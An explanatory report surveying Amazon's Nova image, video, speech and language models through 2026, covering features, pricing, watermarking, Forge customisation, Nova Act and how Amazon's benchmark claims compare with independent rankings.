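Try-on was inpainting guided by a picture instead of a text prompt. According to AWS's *Virtual try-on*, it took three images: the photograph to change, a picture of the product, and a mask marking where the product should go. Canvas redrew the marked area with the product in it, preserved the rest, and could return up to five versions. AWS had tuned the feature for clothes, accessories and furniture, but said it could also insert a logo or text, which partly made up for Canvas's poor lettering.

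Canvas had no information about a person's measurements or a sofa's dimensions. AWS warned in its service card that size, fit and scale might be wrong, and that the model could invent sides of a product not shown in its photograph. It might also change other clothes in the image when a customer added an outer layer.

たかくに (2025), an engineer at the Japanese company Classmethod, described a test of this kind a week after the launch in *Amazon Nova Canvas の virtual try-on で試着させたいユーザーを限定してみた*. The engineer gave Canvas a picture of several men and a golden jacket. With the default settings, Canvas put the jacket on only one of the men, even with different starting noise, and changed the colour of his trousers. A shop could use such pictures to suggest how a jacket might look, but not to promise that it would fit.

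### Reel's six-second shots

The first version of Reel produced six-second clips at 1280 × 720 pixels and 24 frames per second. Customers could start from text alone or supply an image as the first frame, for example to animate a product photograph. They could direct the camera with phrases such as "zoom" and "dolly forward", and Amazon said Reel supported more than 20 camera movements. ETCentric's *AWS Updates Nova Reels and Adds Nova Sonic Voice Model* (2025) described Reel as Amazon's first step into generative video.

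Amazon had promised two-minute videos within months, and it delivered them in April 2025. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova Reel 1.1*, the new version joined up to 20 six-second shots. In the automated mode, the customer wrote one prompt of up to 4,000 characters and chose a length between 12 and 120 seconds, and Reel divided the video into shots. In the manual mode, the customer wrote up to 512 characters for each shot and could supply its first frame. Reel returned both the joined video and the separate shots, usually after a few minutes.

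Keeping a character or place the same from shot to shot is the hard part of making a longer video. AWS said the style stayed consistent, but its examples mostly avoided this problem. Its two-minute automated example showed 20 unrelated landscapes, from a Norwegian fjord to a New Zealand cave, so nothing had to reappear. The manual example followed a penguin across a glacier in eight shots, and AWS supplied a starting image for each. A customer who wanted a recurring character would probably have had to prepare such images too, perhaps in Canvas.

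Neither version of Reel produced sound. AWS's video team had added the music in the example videos by hand.

### How Amazon tested the models

Amazon used two automatic measures for Canvas. TIFA checks whether a picture contains what the prompt described, using a model that can interpret images to answer questions about it. ImageReward uses a reward model to predict how much people would like a picture. On about 4,000 prompts, Canvas scored 0.897 on TIFA, where 1 is the maximum, and the open-weight Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 0.891. The gap was wider on ImageReward, where Canvas scored 1.250 and Stable Diffusion scored 1.082 on 10,000 prompts. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 scored 0.863 on TIFA and 1.052 on ImageReward. Amazon published no automatic scores for Google's Imagen 3.

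For the human comparisons, Amazon hired an outside company whose raters saw two results side by side without knowing which model had made which. Canvas faced DALL-E 3 and Imagen 3 on about 1,000 prompts. Reel faced Runway's Gen-3 Alpha and Luma Labs' Luma 1.6 on about 700, and the majority among three raters decided each comparison. The table gives the results in percent:

| Comparison | Nova won | Tie | Nova lost |
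|---|---|---|---|
| Canvas and DALL-E 3, overall preference | 54.5 | 6.4 | 39.1 |
| Canvas and DALL-E 3, following the prompt | 39.4 | 22.5 | 38.1 |
| Canvas and Imagen 3, overall preference | 48.2 | 5.3 | 46.5 |
| Canvas and Imagen 3, following the prompt | 38.4 | 28.1 | 33.5 |
| Reel and Gen-3 Alpha, video quality | 56.4 | 9.9 | 33.7 |
| Reel and Gen-3 Alpha, consistency | 67.0 | 9.1 | 23.9 |
| Reel and Luma 1.6, video quality | 51.1 | 3.4 | 45.5 |
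| Reel and Luma 1.6, consistency | 74.7 | 5.1 | 20.2 |

Nova won more often than it lost in every row, but Amazon gave no margins of error here. If each of *N* prompts produced one verdict, and *W* and *L* are the shares of wins and losses, the margin on the lead is roughly:

1.96 × √((W + L − (W − L)²) / N)

For overall preference between Canvas and Imagen 3, this gives a margin of 6 points, and Canvas led by only 1.7. Canvas's leads in following the prompt were also within the margin, as was Reel's lead over Luma 1.6 in video quality. The convincing results are that raters preferred Canvas's pictures to DALL-E 3's and Reel's videos to Gen-3 Alpha's, and that Reel kept subjects and backgrounds steadier than either rival video model.

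Amazon counted the amount of motion under video quality, so a nearly still clip could have won on consistency, which is easier to achieve when little moves. This may partly explain why Reel led Luma 1.6 by 54 points on consistency and by less than 6 on quality, but Amazon published nothing that would confirm or rule this out.

A win rate also does not measure how many results are good enough to publish, since the better of two bad clips still wins. Amazon took Reel's prompts and some of Canvas's from public benchmarks, whereas AWS's service card listed misrepresenting the product first among the errors that could harm an advertiser. The comparisons did not test editing, which was much of Canvas's appeal, and they excluded any prompt where a safety filter stopped Canvas or its rival from producing an image. AWS later reported that Canvas accepted about 98% of harmless prompts in its tests,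 but Reel 1.1 only 92%. Customers could not switch the filters off, so roughly one harmless video request in 13 might have failed.

### Watermarks, credentials and copyright

AWS's service card for Canvas describes an advertising campaign. The marketing team photographs a product, has Canvas place it in different settings until the result looks right, then retouches and publishes the picture. The company then has to consider whether viewers can find out that AI made the picture, and whether anyone will sue.

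Canvas and Reel marked everything they produced with an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels that software can detect. Amazon said it had made the watermark more robust to rotation, resizing, flipping and colour inversion. In videos, the watermark was in every frame and withstood compression with H.264, a common video format. Amazon's detector returned a confidence score, because editing can weaken the pattern.

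Amazon's report gave no detection rates for its watermark, and an image without the watermark may come from another company's model. TVBEurope's *Amazon takes on OpenAI with new AI video generation capabilities* therefore overstated what watermarking does when it reported that the source of an image could "always be traced".

Canvas also attached Content Credentials, a record stored with the file that names the model, the platform and the kind of task. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, maintains the standard. AWS added the credentials to Reel 1.1 in June 2025, according to AWS News Feed (2025). Anyone could read them with a free online tool, but AWS acknowledged in its documentation that someone could remove them. The watermark was harder to remove because it was part of the picture.

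The copyright protection probably mattered more to advertisers. AWS offered an indemnity, with no limit on the amount, for the output of generally available Nova models. If a photographer claimed that a picture from Canvas infringed copyright, AWS would protect the customer against the claim. A separate indemnity covered claims about the training data. Advertisers show their pictures to as many people as possible, which makes the advertisers easy to find and worth suing. A model that made slightly worse pictures but came with this protection could well have been the better choice for them.

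The indemnity covered only intellectual property. AWS left customers responsible for obeying other laws, including those on biometric privacy and digital replicas of people. A retailer that used try-on with photographs of real shoppers would have had to consider both kinds of law.

### Canvas among the image models of early 2026

Independent rankings ask people to choose between two anonymous results for the same prompt, as Amazon's raters did, but with many more models and voters. They turn the votes into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. The expected share of votes for model A against model B is:

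1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes.

OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026) reproduced the rankings of the voting site Arena as of February 2026. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 led 46 image models with 1248 points, followed by two versions of Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image with 1237 and 1233. xAI's Grok Imagine had 1174 and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 Max had 1169. Canvas was in neither this ranking nor a separate ranking of 36 image editors.

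Canvas's absence from Arena's ranking does not necessarily mean it was a bad model. Arena did not exclude Amazon as such, since the same page ranked Nova Lite and Nova Pro for their understanding of images. Amazon's own tests of Canvas against two models that Arena did rank allow a rough estimate of its rating. In February 2026, Imagen 3 ranked 30th with 1059 points and DALL-E 3 ranked 43rd with 969. Excluding ties, Canvas had won 51% of its comparisons with Imagen 3 and 58% of those with DALL-E 3, which correspond to leads of about 6 and 58 points. Those leads would give Canvas a rating between 1027 and 1065, and a place somewhere between 27th and 35th. GPT Image 1.5 would have beaten it in about three of every four votes.

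The estimate relies on Amazon's figures, and Arena's voters wrote different prompts, but only a very large error would put Canvas near the top. Canvas was competitive in December 2024, but its rivals then improved much faster. Amazon's 2025 updates gave customers more control over the pictures, but AWS's announcements reported no gain in general image quality. By the end of that year, Amazon was also previewing Omni, which could produce images itself.

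Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* did not include Canvas either. By September 2026 it ranked 165 models, including two of Amazon's older Titan image generators at 152nd and 158th.

### Reel among the video models of early 2026

Video changed even faster. Reel's shots were silent and lasted six seconds, but by October 2025 people expected every video model to produce 10 to 15 seconds with matching sound and speech, according to Moore (2025) in *There is no God Tier video model*. Moore works at the investment firm a16z, which has an interest in the field, but the rankings support the point about sound. In the February 2026 ranking, Google's Veo 3 scored 1340 points with sound and 1256 without, a gap that corresponds to the version with sound winning 62% of the votes.

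The top-ranked video model changed often. When xAI released Grok Imagine 1.0 in early 2026, it immediately took first place in Artificial Analysis' video rankings, ahead of Runway Gen-4.5, Kling 2.5 Turbo and Veo 3.1, according to *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*. On 6 March, Google held the first three places in Arena's ranking (2026), with OpenAI fourth and xAI sixth. By April, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 was first in Magic Hour's *Text to Video Model Leaderboard* (2026), which combined three public rankings.

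Reel was not among the 41 models in Magic Hour's table. It had beaten Runway's Gen-3 Alpha in 2024, but by 2026 Runway was competing with Gen-4.5. Reel had also narrowly beaten Luma 1.6 on quality, but Luma's newer Ray 2 was only 40th in the table. In the table's Arena ratings, Veo 3.1 led Ray 2 by 315 points, enough to win about 86% of votes between the two. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of Reel 1.1 against these models, but it would have needed a very large improvement over the first version to come near the leaders.

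## What did the second generation, including Omni, add?

On 2 December 2025, a year after the first Nova launch, Amazon announced four Nova 2 models at re:Invent. Three of them could reason step by step before they answered, which Premier could not do. One of the three, Omni, could also make images, until then a job for Canvas. Amazon set out what each model accepted and produced in a technical report:

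- Nova 2 Lite accepted text, images and video and wrote text. Amazon meant it for everyday work such as customer service and processing documents.
- Nova 2 Pro also accepted sound. Amazon meant it for harder tasks such as software engineering.
- Nova 2 Omni accepted the same inputs as Pro and produced images as well as text.
- Nova 2 Sonic held spoken conversations.

All four had context windows of 1 million tokens. None could make videos, so Reel had no successor in the new generation.

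### Two releases and two previews

Customers could use Lite and Sonic immediately. Pro was only a preview for customers of Nova Forge, a new service for building customised models, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 foundation models now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025). AWS offered Omni on the same terms. Other customers had to ask their AWS account team for access. *Amazon Steps Forward* reported that Forge cost $100,000 a year.

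Pro and Omni seem never to have left preview. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Nova 2* record updates to Sonic in March and May 2026 but no general release of Pro or Omni. Pro still had the preview label in August 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nova 2.0 Pro Preview*. In November 2026, AWS's *Amazon Nova Foundation Models* presented only Lite, a newer Sonic and an embeddings model.

That left Lite as the main Nova 2 model. According to AWS News' *Migrate from Amazon Nova 1 to Amazon Nova 2 on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), AWS was encouraging users of the first-generation Lite, Pro and even Premier to move to it in March 2026. Nova 2 Lite could write up to 65,000 tokens in one reply, compared with Premier's 25,000, so a developer could ask for a much longer program at once.

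In Amazon's own tests, Nova 2 Lite beat the first-generation Pro on every capability test they shared except two, which measured reading text in images and finding items on a screen. These results contradict Amazon's October 2026 guide, which still called the old Pro its "most capable multimodal model".

### How extended thinking works

A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token it writes, so it can do little calculation on a hard question if it answers at once. With extended thinking, the model first writes intermediate steps, which become part of the text it works from. It can then use an early result in a later step, or correct a mistake before the customer sees the answer.

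Extended thinking was off by default on Nova 2, but developers could turn it on and choose low, medium or high effort. An earlier version of AWS's guide, *Understanding model reasoning with extended reasoning*, recommended low effort for reviewing code, medium for complicated debugging, and high for mathematical proofs or the design of complex systems. It advised leaving extended thinking off for simple questions such as the capital of France.

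AWS charged for reasoning tokens as output. The price per token was the same at each level, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nova 2.0 Lite*, so a higher setting cost more only because the model wrote more. One of AWS's sample prompts asks for a plan to cut transport costs between 5 warehouses, 12 distribution centres and 200 shops, with no shop more than 50 miles from a centre. Suppose the final answer is 1,000 tokens long. At Lite's price of $2.50 per million output tokens, the cost could change like this:

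| Effort | Reasoning tokens | Total output tokens | Cost of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 | 1,000 | 0.25 cents |
| Low | 2,000 (assumed) | 3,000 | 0.75 cents |
| Medium | 8,000 (assumed) | 9,000 | 2.25 cents |
| High | 32,000 (maximum) | 33,000 | 8.25 cents |

The figures for low and medium effort are illustrations, because AWS gave a maximum only for high effort. At that maximum, the answer costs 33 times as much as it does without thinking. Eight cents is very little for a logistics plan, but the extra cost would be significant for a company that sorts a million emails a day.

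Customers also paid for reasoning they could not read. AWS's *Reasoning capabilities* explains that Lite's replies showed "[REDACTED]" in place of the reasoning. Developers could not check whether a wrong answer came from a bad assumption or an arithmetic error.

The extra tokens improved the answers. Amazon published a chart showing Lite's accuracy on programming problems rising with each effort level. On Artificial Analysis' index, which combines ten tests, Pro scored 42 without thinking and 62 at medium effort. Lite and Pro also had two built-in tools. Web grounding searched the internet and cited what it found, and a code interpreter ran programs the model wrote, so the model could calculate a sum instead of predicting its digits.

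### Amazon's test results for Lite and Pro

Amazon had left Google's models and all reasoning models out of its comparisons for Premier. This time it included both. The table gives some of the scores that Amazon published, in percent:

| Test | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite | Nova 2 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 73.3 | 80.9 | 81.6 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 89.8 |
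| GPQA Diamond | 56.9 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 83.4 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 17.3 | 91.0 | 92.3 | 87.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| IFBench | 36.2 | 70.8 | 80.2 | 57.3 | 72.9 | 70.4 |
| τ²-bench Telecom | 38.3 | 76.0 | 92.7 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 87.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | 52.4 | 61.8 | 63.5 | 69.0 | 76.0 | 81.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.4 | 53.6 | 61.5 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 76.2 |

MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro are harder versions of MMLU and MMMU. AIME is a mathematics competition for American school students. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions of kinds that were probably not in its training data. In τ²-bench Telecom, the model acts as a phone company's service agent, using software tools and dealing with a simulated customer.

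The improvement over Premier was very large, especially in mathematics, where extended thinking helps most. Amazon said Lite cost one seventh as much as Premier and ran up to five times as fast. Lite also made better use of a long context. On LongCodeBench, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about up to a million tokens of code, Premier had scored 42%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Lite and Pro both scored 84%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which both scored 82%.

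Pro led the table in following instructions and in the telecom test. It trailed all three rivals in general knowledge, science, questions about images and software engineering. In the opening pages of its report, Amazon gave Pro's SWE-bench score as 70.0%, not 61.5%. Amazon got the higher score by using its own scaffold and extra computing during the test. Anthropic had also published a score of 82.0% for Sonnet 4.5 with extra computing, so Pro was at least 12 points behind it with or without the extra computing.

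Amazon's launch announcement instead counted the tests on which Pro was "equal or better" than each rival. Pro met that standard on 10 of 16 tests against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8 of 16 against GPT-5.1, 15 of 19 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8 of 18 against the newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These counts give a one-point lead the same weight as a 15-point deficit, and they depend on which tests Amazon chose. Amazon had also corrected two of the benchmarks and measured many of the rivals' scores on them. The corrections may well have been improvements, and Amazon published the corrected data so that others could check. Still, Pro's results look best on the tests that Amazon ran for all the models.

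Lite did better against its rivals' smaller models. By Amazon's count, it matched or beat Claude Haiku 4.5 on 13 of 15 tests, GPT-5 Mini on 11 of 17 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 14 of 18. Haiku's two clear wins were in practical programming. It fixed 73.3% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, compared with Lite's 53.6%, and completed 41.8% of a set of command-line tasks, compared with Lite's 32.5%.

Lite and Pro also scored less than two points apart in general knowledge, science, mathematics and questions about images, although Pro cost four times as much per token. Pro was worth the higher price mainly for software engineering and long tasks with many tools, where it still had to compete with Claude.

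### Omni and the chain of models it replaced

Suppose an advertiser wants to turn a filmed product demonstration into a poster. With separate models, one transcribes the speech and another describes still frames from the video. A language model uses both texts to write a prompt for an image model, which draws the poster. If the presenter says "this is the part people love" while pointing at a handle, the remark appears only in the transcript and the handle only in the frame description, so the language model may never connect the two.

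Omni processed the pictures and the sound together and could draw the poster itself. Developers also had fewer models to connect, pay for and update, the advantage that AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova 2 Omni in Preview* (2025) stressed most. Omni accepted text in more than 200 languages and speech in 10. It did not produce speech or video, so it fell short of the any-to-any model that Amazon had promised for the middle of 2025.

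Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* contains a transcript of Amazon's session on Omni. In the session, Ashwin Swaminathan, a director of applied science at Amazon, argued that understanding and generation improve each other when one model learns both. This is plausible because, when editing an image, a model has to identify which pixels belong to a bicycle to turn it red without changing the street behind it. However, Amazon published no experiment comparing joint training with separate training. It also did not explain how Omni produced images, so it is unclear whether Omni used diffusion, as Canvas did.

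In the same session, Satoru Yamamoto of the advertising company Dentsu Digital described using Omni to replace a chain of models that predicted how well video advertisements would perform. The older system reduced each video to key frames, turned the frames into written summaries and analysed the sound separately. With Omni, Dentsu could submit the video itself, and Yamamoto reported a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and actual performance. That would be a very good result for advertising, but he did not give the number of videos or the older system's score, or say whether the test excluded videos used to build the prediction.

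Chaining separate models has one clear advantage, which is that a developer can replace the weakest one. A customer who liked Omni's video analysis but not the images it generated would have had to use another company's model for the images, which would have meant chaining models again.

### Omni's scores

Omni scored 80.7% on MMLU-Pro and 92.1% on AIME 2025, almost the same as Lite, so its extra abilities came with little loss in performance. Amazon charged the same price for text on both models. Omni was probably about the same size as Lite and no more powerful, but it could also process audio and generate images.

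Its best results were in sound. The usual measure for transcription is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript

Omni had a word error rate of 4.7%, or about one error in 21 words, on audiobook recordings in several languages, compared with 5.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-transcribe and 6.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It averaged 75.3% on MMAU, which tests reasoning about speech, music and other sounds, while Gemini averaged 67.4% and OpenAI's audio model 60.8%. Omni could also tell apart up to three speakers in a recording.

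The tests most relevant to Amazon's case for a single model combine pictures and sound, and Omni had no clear lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash on them. Omni scored 77.9% on Video-MME, compared with Gemini's 74.4%. On MAVERIX, whose questions require both the pictures and the sound, Omni scored 66.6% and Gemini 67.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash could also process video with its soundtrack, so the main difference was that Omni could generate images.

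For image generation, Amazon again used a blind test with outside raters, who compared Omni with five other models on 1,000 prompts. Amazon calculated the win rate as wins plus half of the ties, so 50% means that the two models are equal:

| Omni against | All prompts | People | Text in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Canvas | 85.8 | 86.9 | 94.8 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [pro] | 63.3 | 68.4 | 79.7 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [max] | 59.8 | 63.7 | 62.1 |
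| GPT Image-1 | 42.3 | 49.2 | 39.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 39.2 | 42.1 | 38.1 |

Omni was much better than Canvas, especially in lettering, although only about 4% of the prompts tested that. Against the OpenAI and Google models, it was 8 and 11 points below an even result, while the margin of error with 1,000 prompts is at most about 3 points. The table therefore does not support Swaminathan's claim in the session that Omni was comparable to those models.

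The scores were closer for image editing. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, graded the edits from 1 to 5, and Omni averaged 4.12, compared with 4.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 4.20 for GPT Image-1. Omni trailed the other four models most at changing the background, where it scored 3.41 and they scored between 4.13 and 4.57. This weakness would have mattered to advertisers, because AWS had suggested placing products in new settings as one of the main uses for Canvas.

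Few companies could test whether these results held for their own work, because Omni was available only as a preview for subscribers to a $100,000 service. *Amazon Steps Forward* overstated this access when it called Omni the only "widely available" reasoning model with its range of inputs and outputs. Someone who had used Canvas for a few cents could not switch to Omni without subscribing.

### Sonic and Nova 2.5 Sonic

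Nova 2 Sonic spoke English, French, Italian, German, Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi. It could also work on tasks in the background, so a caller could ask it to book a flight and talk about something else while the booking went through. Users could switch between speaking and typing within a conversation.

Amazon compared Sonic with OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Live. Sonic had the lowest word error rate on short recordings in seven languages, at 6.5%, followed by GPT-Realtime at 8.4%. On recordings of real meetings, Sonic got about 30% of the words wrong, though the other models did worse. On complex requests that required several software functions, Sonic scored 65.2% and GPT-Realtime 28.7%. This gap means little, because Amazon could not get GPT-Realtime to call more than one function at a time, and OpenAI reported 66% for its own model on the same benchmark.

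Listeners who compared replies preferred Sonic to Gemini in every language except Portuguese. Results against GPT-Realtime were mixed. Sonic's male Spanish voice won 68.4% of the votes, its male American voice 53.9% and its male Portuguese voice 26.3%. Amazon used 200 conversations for the English voices, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points, so the American result could be due to chance.

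Amazon also told the listeners to ignore the pause before each reply. This favored Sonic, which took a median of 1.39 seconds to start speaking, compared with 0.98 for GPT-Realtime and 0.63 for Gemini. On the phone, a pause that long can make a caller wonder whether anyone is there.

AWS cut Sonic's typical delay by 0.15 seconds in March 2026. In May, it reported that Sonic's speech differed from the intended text in 88% fewer cases on an internal test. The May update focused on phone numbers, addresses and amounts of money, where one wrong digit can make a call useless. Nova 2.5 Sonic followed later in 2026 with the same seven languages. Amazon described it as faster, better at following instructions and more accurate when using software tools, but gave no figures.

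### Nova Multimodal Embeddings

Amazon released Nova Multimodal Embeddings in October 2025, shortly before Nova 2. Like the earlier Titan embeddings model, it produced lists of numbers for searching by meaning, but it accepted documents, images, video and sound as well as text. Someone could type "a goalkeeper saves a penalty" and find that moment in a film that had no written description, or use a photograph to search for similar products.

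Customers could choose from four list lengths. The model used Matryoshka Representation Learning, a training method that puts the most useful information at the start of each list. A company with millions of videos could therefore keep only the first part of each list to save storage, though it would lose some accuracy.

### How Nova Forge built a custom model

Ordinary fine-tuning starts with a finished model. It works well for teaching a format or a narrow task, such as the video search example with Micro, but less well for teaching a whole field of knowledge. AWS argued in *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* that fine-tuning comes "too late" for this, because the model has already formed most of its knowledge and habits.

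A customer could instead continue a model's pretraining on company documents. This risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model gets worse at its old skills as it learns new material. A bank might end up with a model that has learned its regulations thoroughly but no longer follows instructions.

Forge tried to avoid both problems by giving customers copies of Nova from earlier in its training, called checkpoints, together with some of Amazon's training data. At launch, customers could build on Nova 2 Lite in these steps:

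1. The customer subscribes and chooses a checkpoint from the end of pretraining, the middle stage of training or the final stage. AWS's *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs* recommends the earliest one for customers with a lot of unlabelled text, because the model is then most able to learn a new field.
2. The customer uploads its own data and chooses which of Amazon's datasets to mix in.
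3. SageMaker AI, AWS's service for training models, runs the training with settings that Amazon has prepared.
4. The customer can fine-tune the result on examples of questions and good answers.
5. The customer can add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and receives a score. The score can come from the customer's own software, such as a chemistry program that rates proposed molecules.
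6. The customer imports the finished model into Bedrock and uses it privately.

The mixing in step 2 works because training reduces the average error over all the data. If a share λ of the data comes from the customer, the quantity to reduce is roughly:

λ × error on the customer's data + (1 − λ) × error on Amazon's data

With λ at 1, training doesn't penalize the model for losing its general skills. At a lower value, losing them raises the total error, so training tends to preserve them. If λ is too low, though, the model learns little about the customer's field. AWS said mixing "significantly" reduced forgetting, but its announcement included no measurements.

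VentureBeat reported that Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, presented Forge as a way to get a frontier model that knows a company's own data. The word "frontier" was generous, because the model customers could build on at launch was Lite, which Amazon itself compared with its rivals' small models. A specialised Lite could still beat a much stronger general model at one company's task, and for many customers that would be enough.

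Forge also tied customers to AWS much more closely than ordinary use of Nova did. A company that only called Nova through Bedrock could switch to Claude by changing a few lines of code. A Forge customer had paid for a subscription and for training, and had probably rebuilt part of its data preparation around SageMaker. AWS promised that each custom model "stays yours", but the promise covered private use inside the customer's AWS account. Nova was not open-weight, and AWS described deployment only on its own services, Bedrock and SageMaker. A customer who left could take its data and its scoring software but would have to train another model from the start.

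A company that customised an open-weight model could run the result anywhere, but it usually could not get the original developer's training data or early checkpoints. Forge was unusual in giving customers access to both, which Amazon called "open training". By December 2026, AWS's Forge team also offered training recipes for Ergo and for open-weight models such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen.

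### Nova Act and its 90% reliability

Nova Act, which became generally available at the same event, let developers build agents that operate websites. A developer described a job, such as entering the details of an insurance claim, in ordinary language. The agent examined the page, divided the job into steps, and clicked, typed and scrolled until it was done. This is useful for older business systems that programs can't connect to in any other way.

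Act ran on a special version of Nova 2 Lite. Amazon trained this version by reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks in hundreds of simulated web environments, where mistakes would not affect real customers.

Amazon advertised Act as 90% reliable. According to Amazon's press release, the figure was for browser workflows "built by early customers". The release did not give the number of customers, workflows or attempts, or define success. Those customers had presumably chosen jobs that suited Act and adjusted their instructions until they worked, so the figure measures how often a prepared routine succeeded. An agent facing an unfamiliar website could do much worse. By October 2026, Amazon was claiming "more than 90% reliability on end-to-end complex tasks", which sounds broader, again without giving a sample or method.

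The 90% could refer to whole jobs or single steps, and the difference is large. If each step of a 20-step job succeeds independently 90% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). To finish 90% of such jobs, an agent has to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. Amazon's later wording, "end-to-end", suggests that it meant whole jobs, which would be a strong result.

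Even so, a company that ran 10,000 jobs a month would have about 1,000 failures. An employee can finish the job if the agent stops and asks for help, but if it enters the wrong amount and reports success, someone has to check all 10,000 jobs. Amazon did not say how many failures were of each kind.

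## How did Nova compare with its rivals on quality and price?

In independent tests, the best Nova model always scored below the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It came fairly close in December 2025 but was far behind again by June 2026. The small first-generation models were among the cheapest on the market. Premier and the Nova 2 models cost much more, and their prices were harder to justify.

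### How the independent tests work

Most of the independent scores come from Artificial Analysis, which tests more than 250 models and combines the results in its Intelligence Index. The index is a weighted average:

index = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + wₙ × sₙ

Each *s* is a model's score out of 100 on one test, and the weights *w* add up to 1. Artificial Analysis gives all models the same instructions, without worked examples, and generally counts only the first answer to each question. This makes the comparison fairer than those in Amazon's tables.

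Scores are comparable only within one version of the index, because Artificial Analysis often replaces the tests. Version 3.0, from September 2025, included tests of general knowledge and competition mathematics. In January 2026, version 4.0 replaced these with harder tests, such as physics research problems and office work. The same model, Amazon's Premier, scored 32 on version 3.0 and 19 on version 4.0.

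Arena, formerly LMArena, gives text models Elo ratings based on blind votes, as it does for image models. Visitors type any prompt they like, so the votes cover requests people really make. However, voters may well prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious right one.

### The gap at four dates

The table compares the best Nova model with the best model from each of the three rivals. Each row uses a different measure.

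| Date | Measure | Nova | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Early version of the index | Nova Pro, about 75 | o1, 90 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 82 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 80 |
| Spring 2025 | GPQA Diamond, percent | Premier, 56.9 | o1, 74.7 | – | – |
| December 2025 | Index, version 3.0 | Nova 2 Pro, 62 | GPT-5.2, 73 | Gemini 3 Pro, 73 | Claude Opus 4.5, 70 |
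| June 2026 | Index, version 4.0 | Nova 2 Pro, 36 | GPT-5.5, 60.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57.2 | Claude Opus 4.8, 61.4 |

The first row comes from a chart that Artificial Analysis (2024) published two weeks after the Nova launch. Nova Pro ranked about tenth among 20 leading models. It was 15 points behind o1, a reasoning model, but only about 5 behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet and slightly ahead of the newest GPT-4o.

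But Nova Pro's lead over GPT-4o depended on which tests were used. On version 4.0, which gives a quarter of its weight to agent tasks, GPT-4o scored 17 (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-4o (Nov '24) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*), Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15.9 (Dataconomy, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct ’24)*, 2026) and Nova Pro 13.

For spring 2025, the table uses scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Premier answered 56.9% correctly, according to LLMBase's *Nova Pro vs. Nova Premier*, and o1 answered 74.7%, according to LLMBase's *o1 vs GPT-4o (Nov '24)*. But o1 was no longer the strongest rival when Premier came out. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had both appeared by mid-April, and the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of capability, rated both above o1. Premier therefore probably trailed the leaders by more than the roughly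 18 points that separated it from o1.

Nova may have fallen behind because it had no reasoning model until December 2025. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's measure rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

Nova 2 then closed much of the gap. Going by the leaders' scores listed in AIgazine, Premier had been 41 points behind them on version 3.0, and Nova 2 Pro was 11 points behind. Pro was only a preview, but Nova 2 Lite, which any Bedrock customer could use, scored almost as high. On version 4.0, Lite scored 34.5 at high effort, according to Design for Online's *Nova 2.0 Lite (high)*, while Pro scored 36 at medium effort.

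By June 2026, the gap had grown to 25 points. Part of the increase came from the new version of the index, which dropped competition mathematics, where Nova 2 Pro had scored 89%. The rest came from the rivals' new models. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists GPT-5.4 at 56.8 and GPT-5.5 at 60.2, and Claude Opus 4.7 at 57.3 and Opus 4.8 at 61.4. OpenAI and Anthropic each gained about four points with a single release, while Amazon released no stronger Nova model.

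The gap kept growing. On version 4.1.1, used in August and September 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 63 and Nova 2 Lite scored 21, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Nova 2.0 Lite*. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* ranked 83 models on version 5.0. It still listed several Nova models, but without scores.

### Public votes and smaller tests

Arena's voters also ranked Nova fairly low. In mid-2025, Nova Pro was 50th of 76 text models, with a rating of 1286, according to AI Stats. *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)* reported that Gemini 3 Pro led Arena's rankings for both text and images in late 2025.

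AWS's Nova 2 Lite had an Arena rating of 1337 in August 2026, 51 points above Nova Pro's. That lead corresponds to winning about 57% of head-to-head votes, though Arena's scale may have shifted between the two ratings. The improvement is modest for a model that scored more than twice as high as Nova Pro on version 4.0. Voters may not notice much of what reasoning adds, because few people ask a chatbot to solve competition mathematics.

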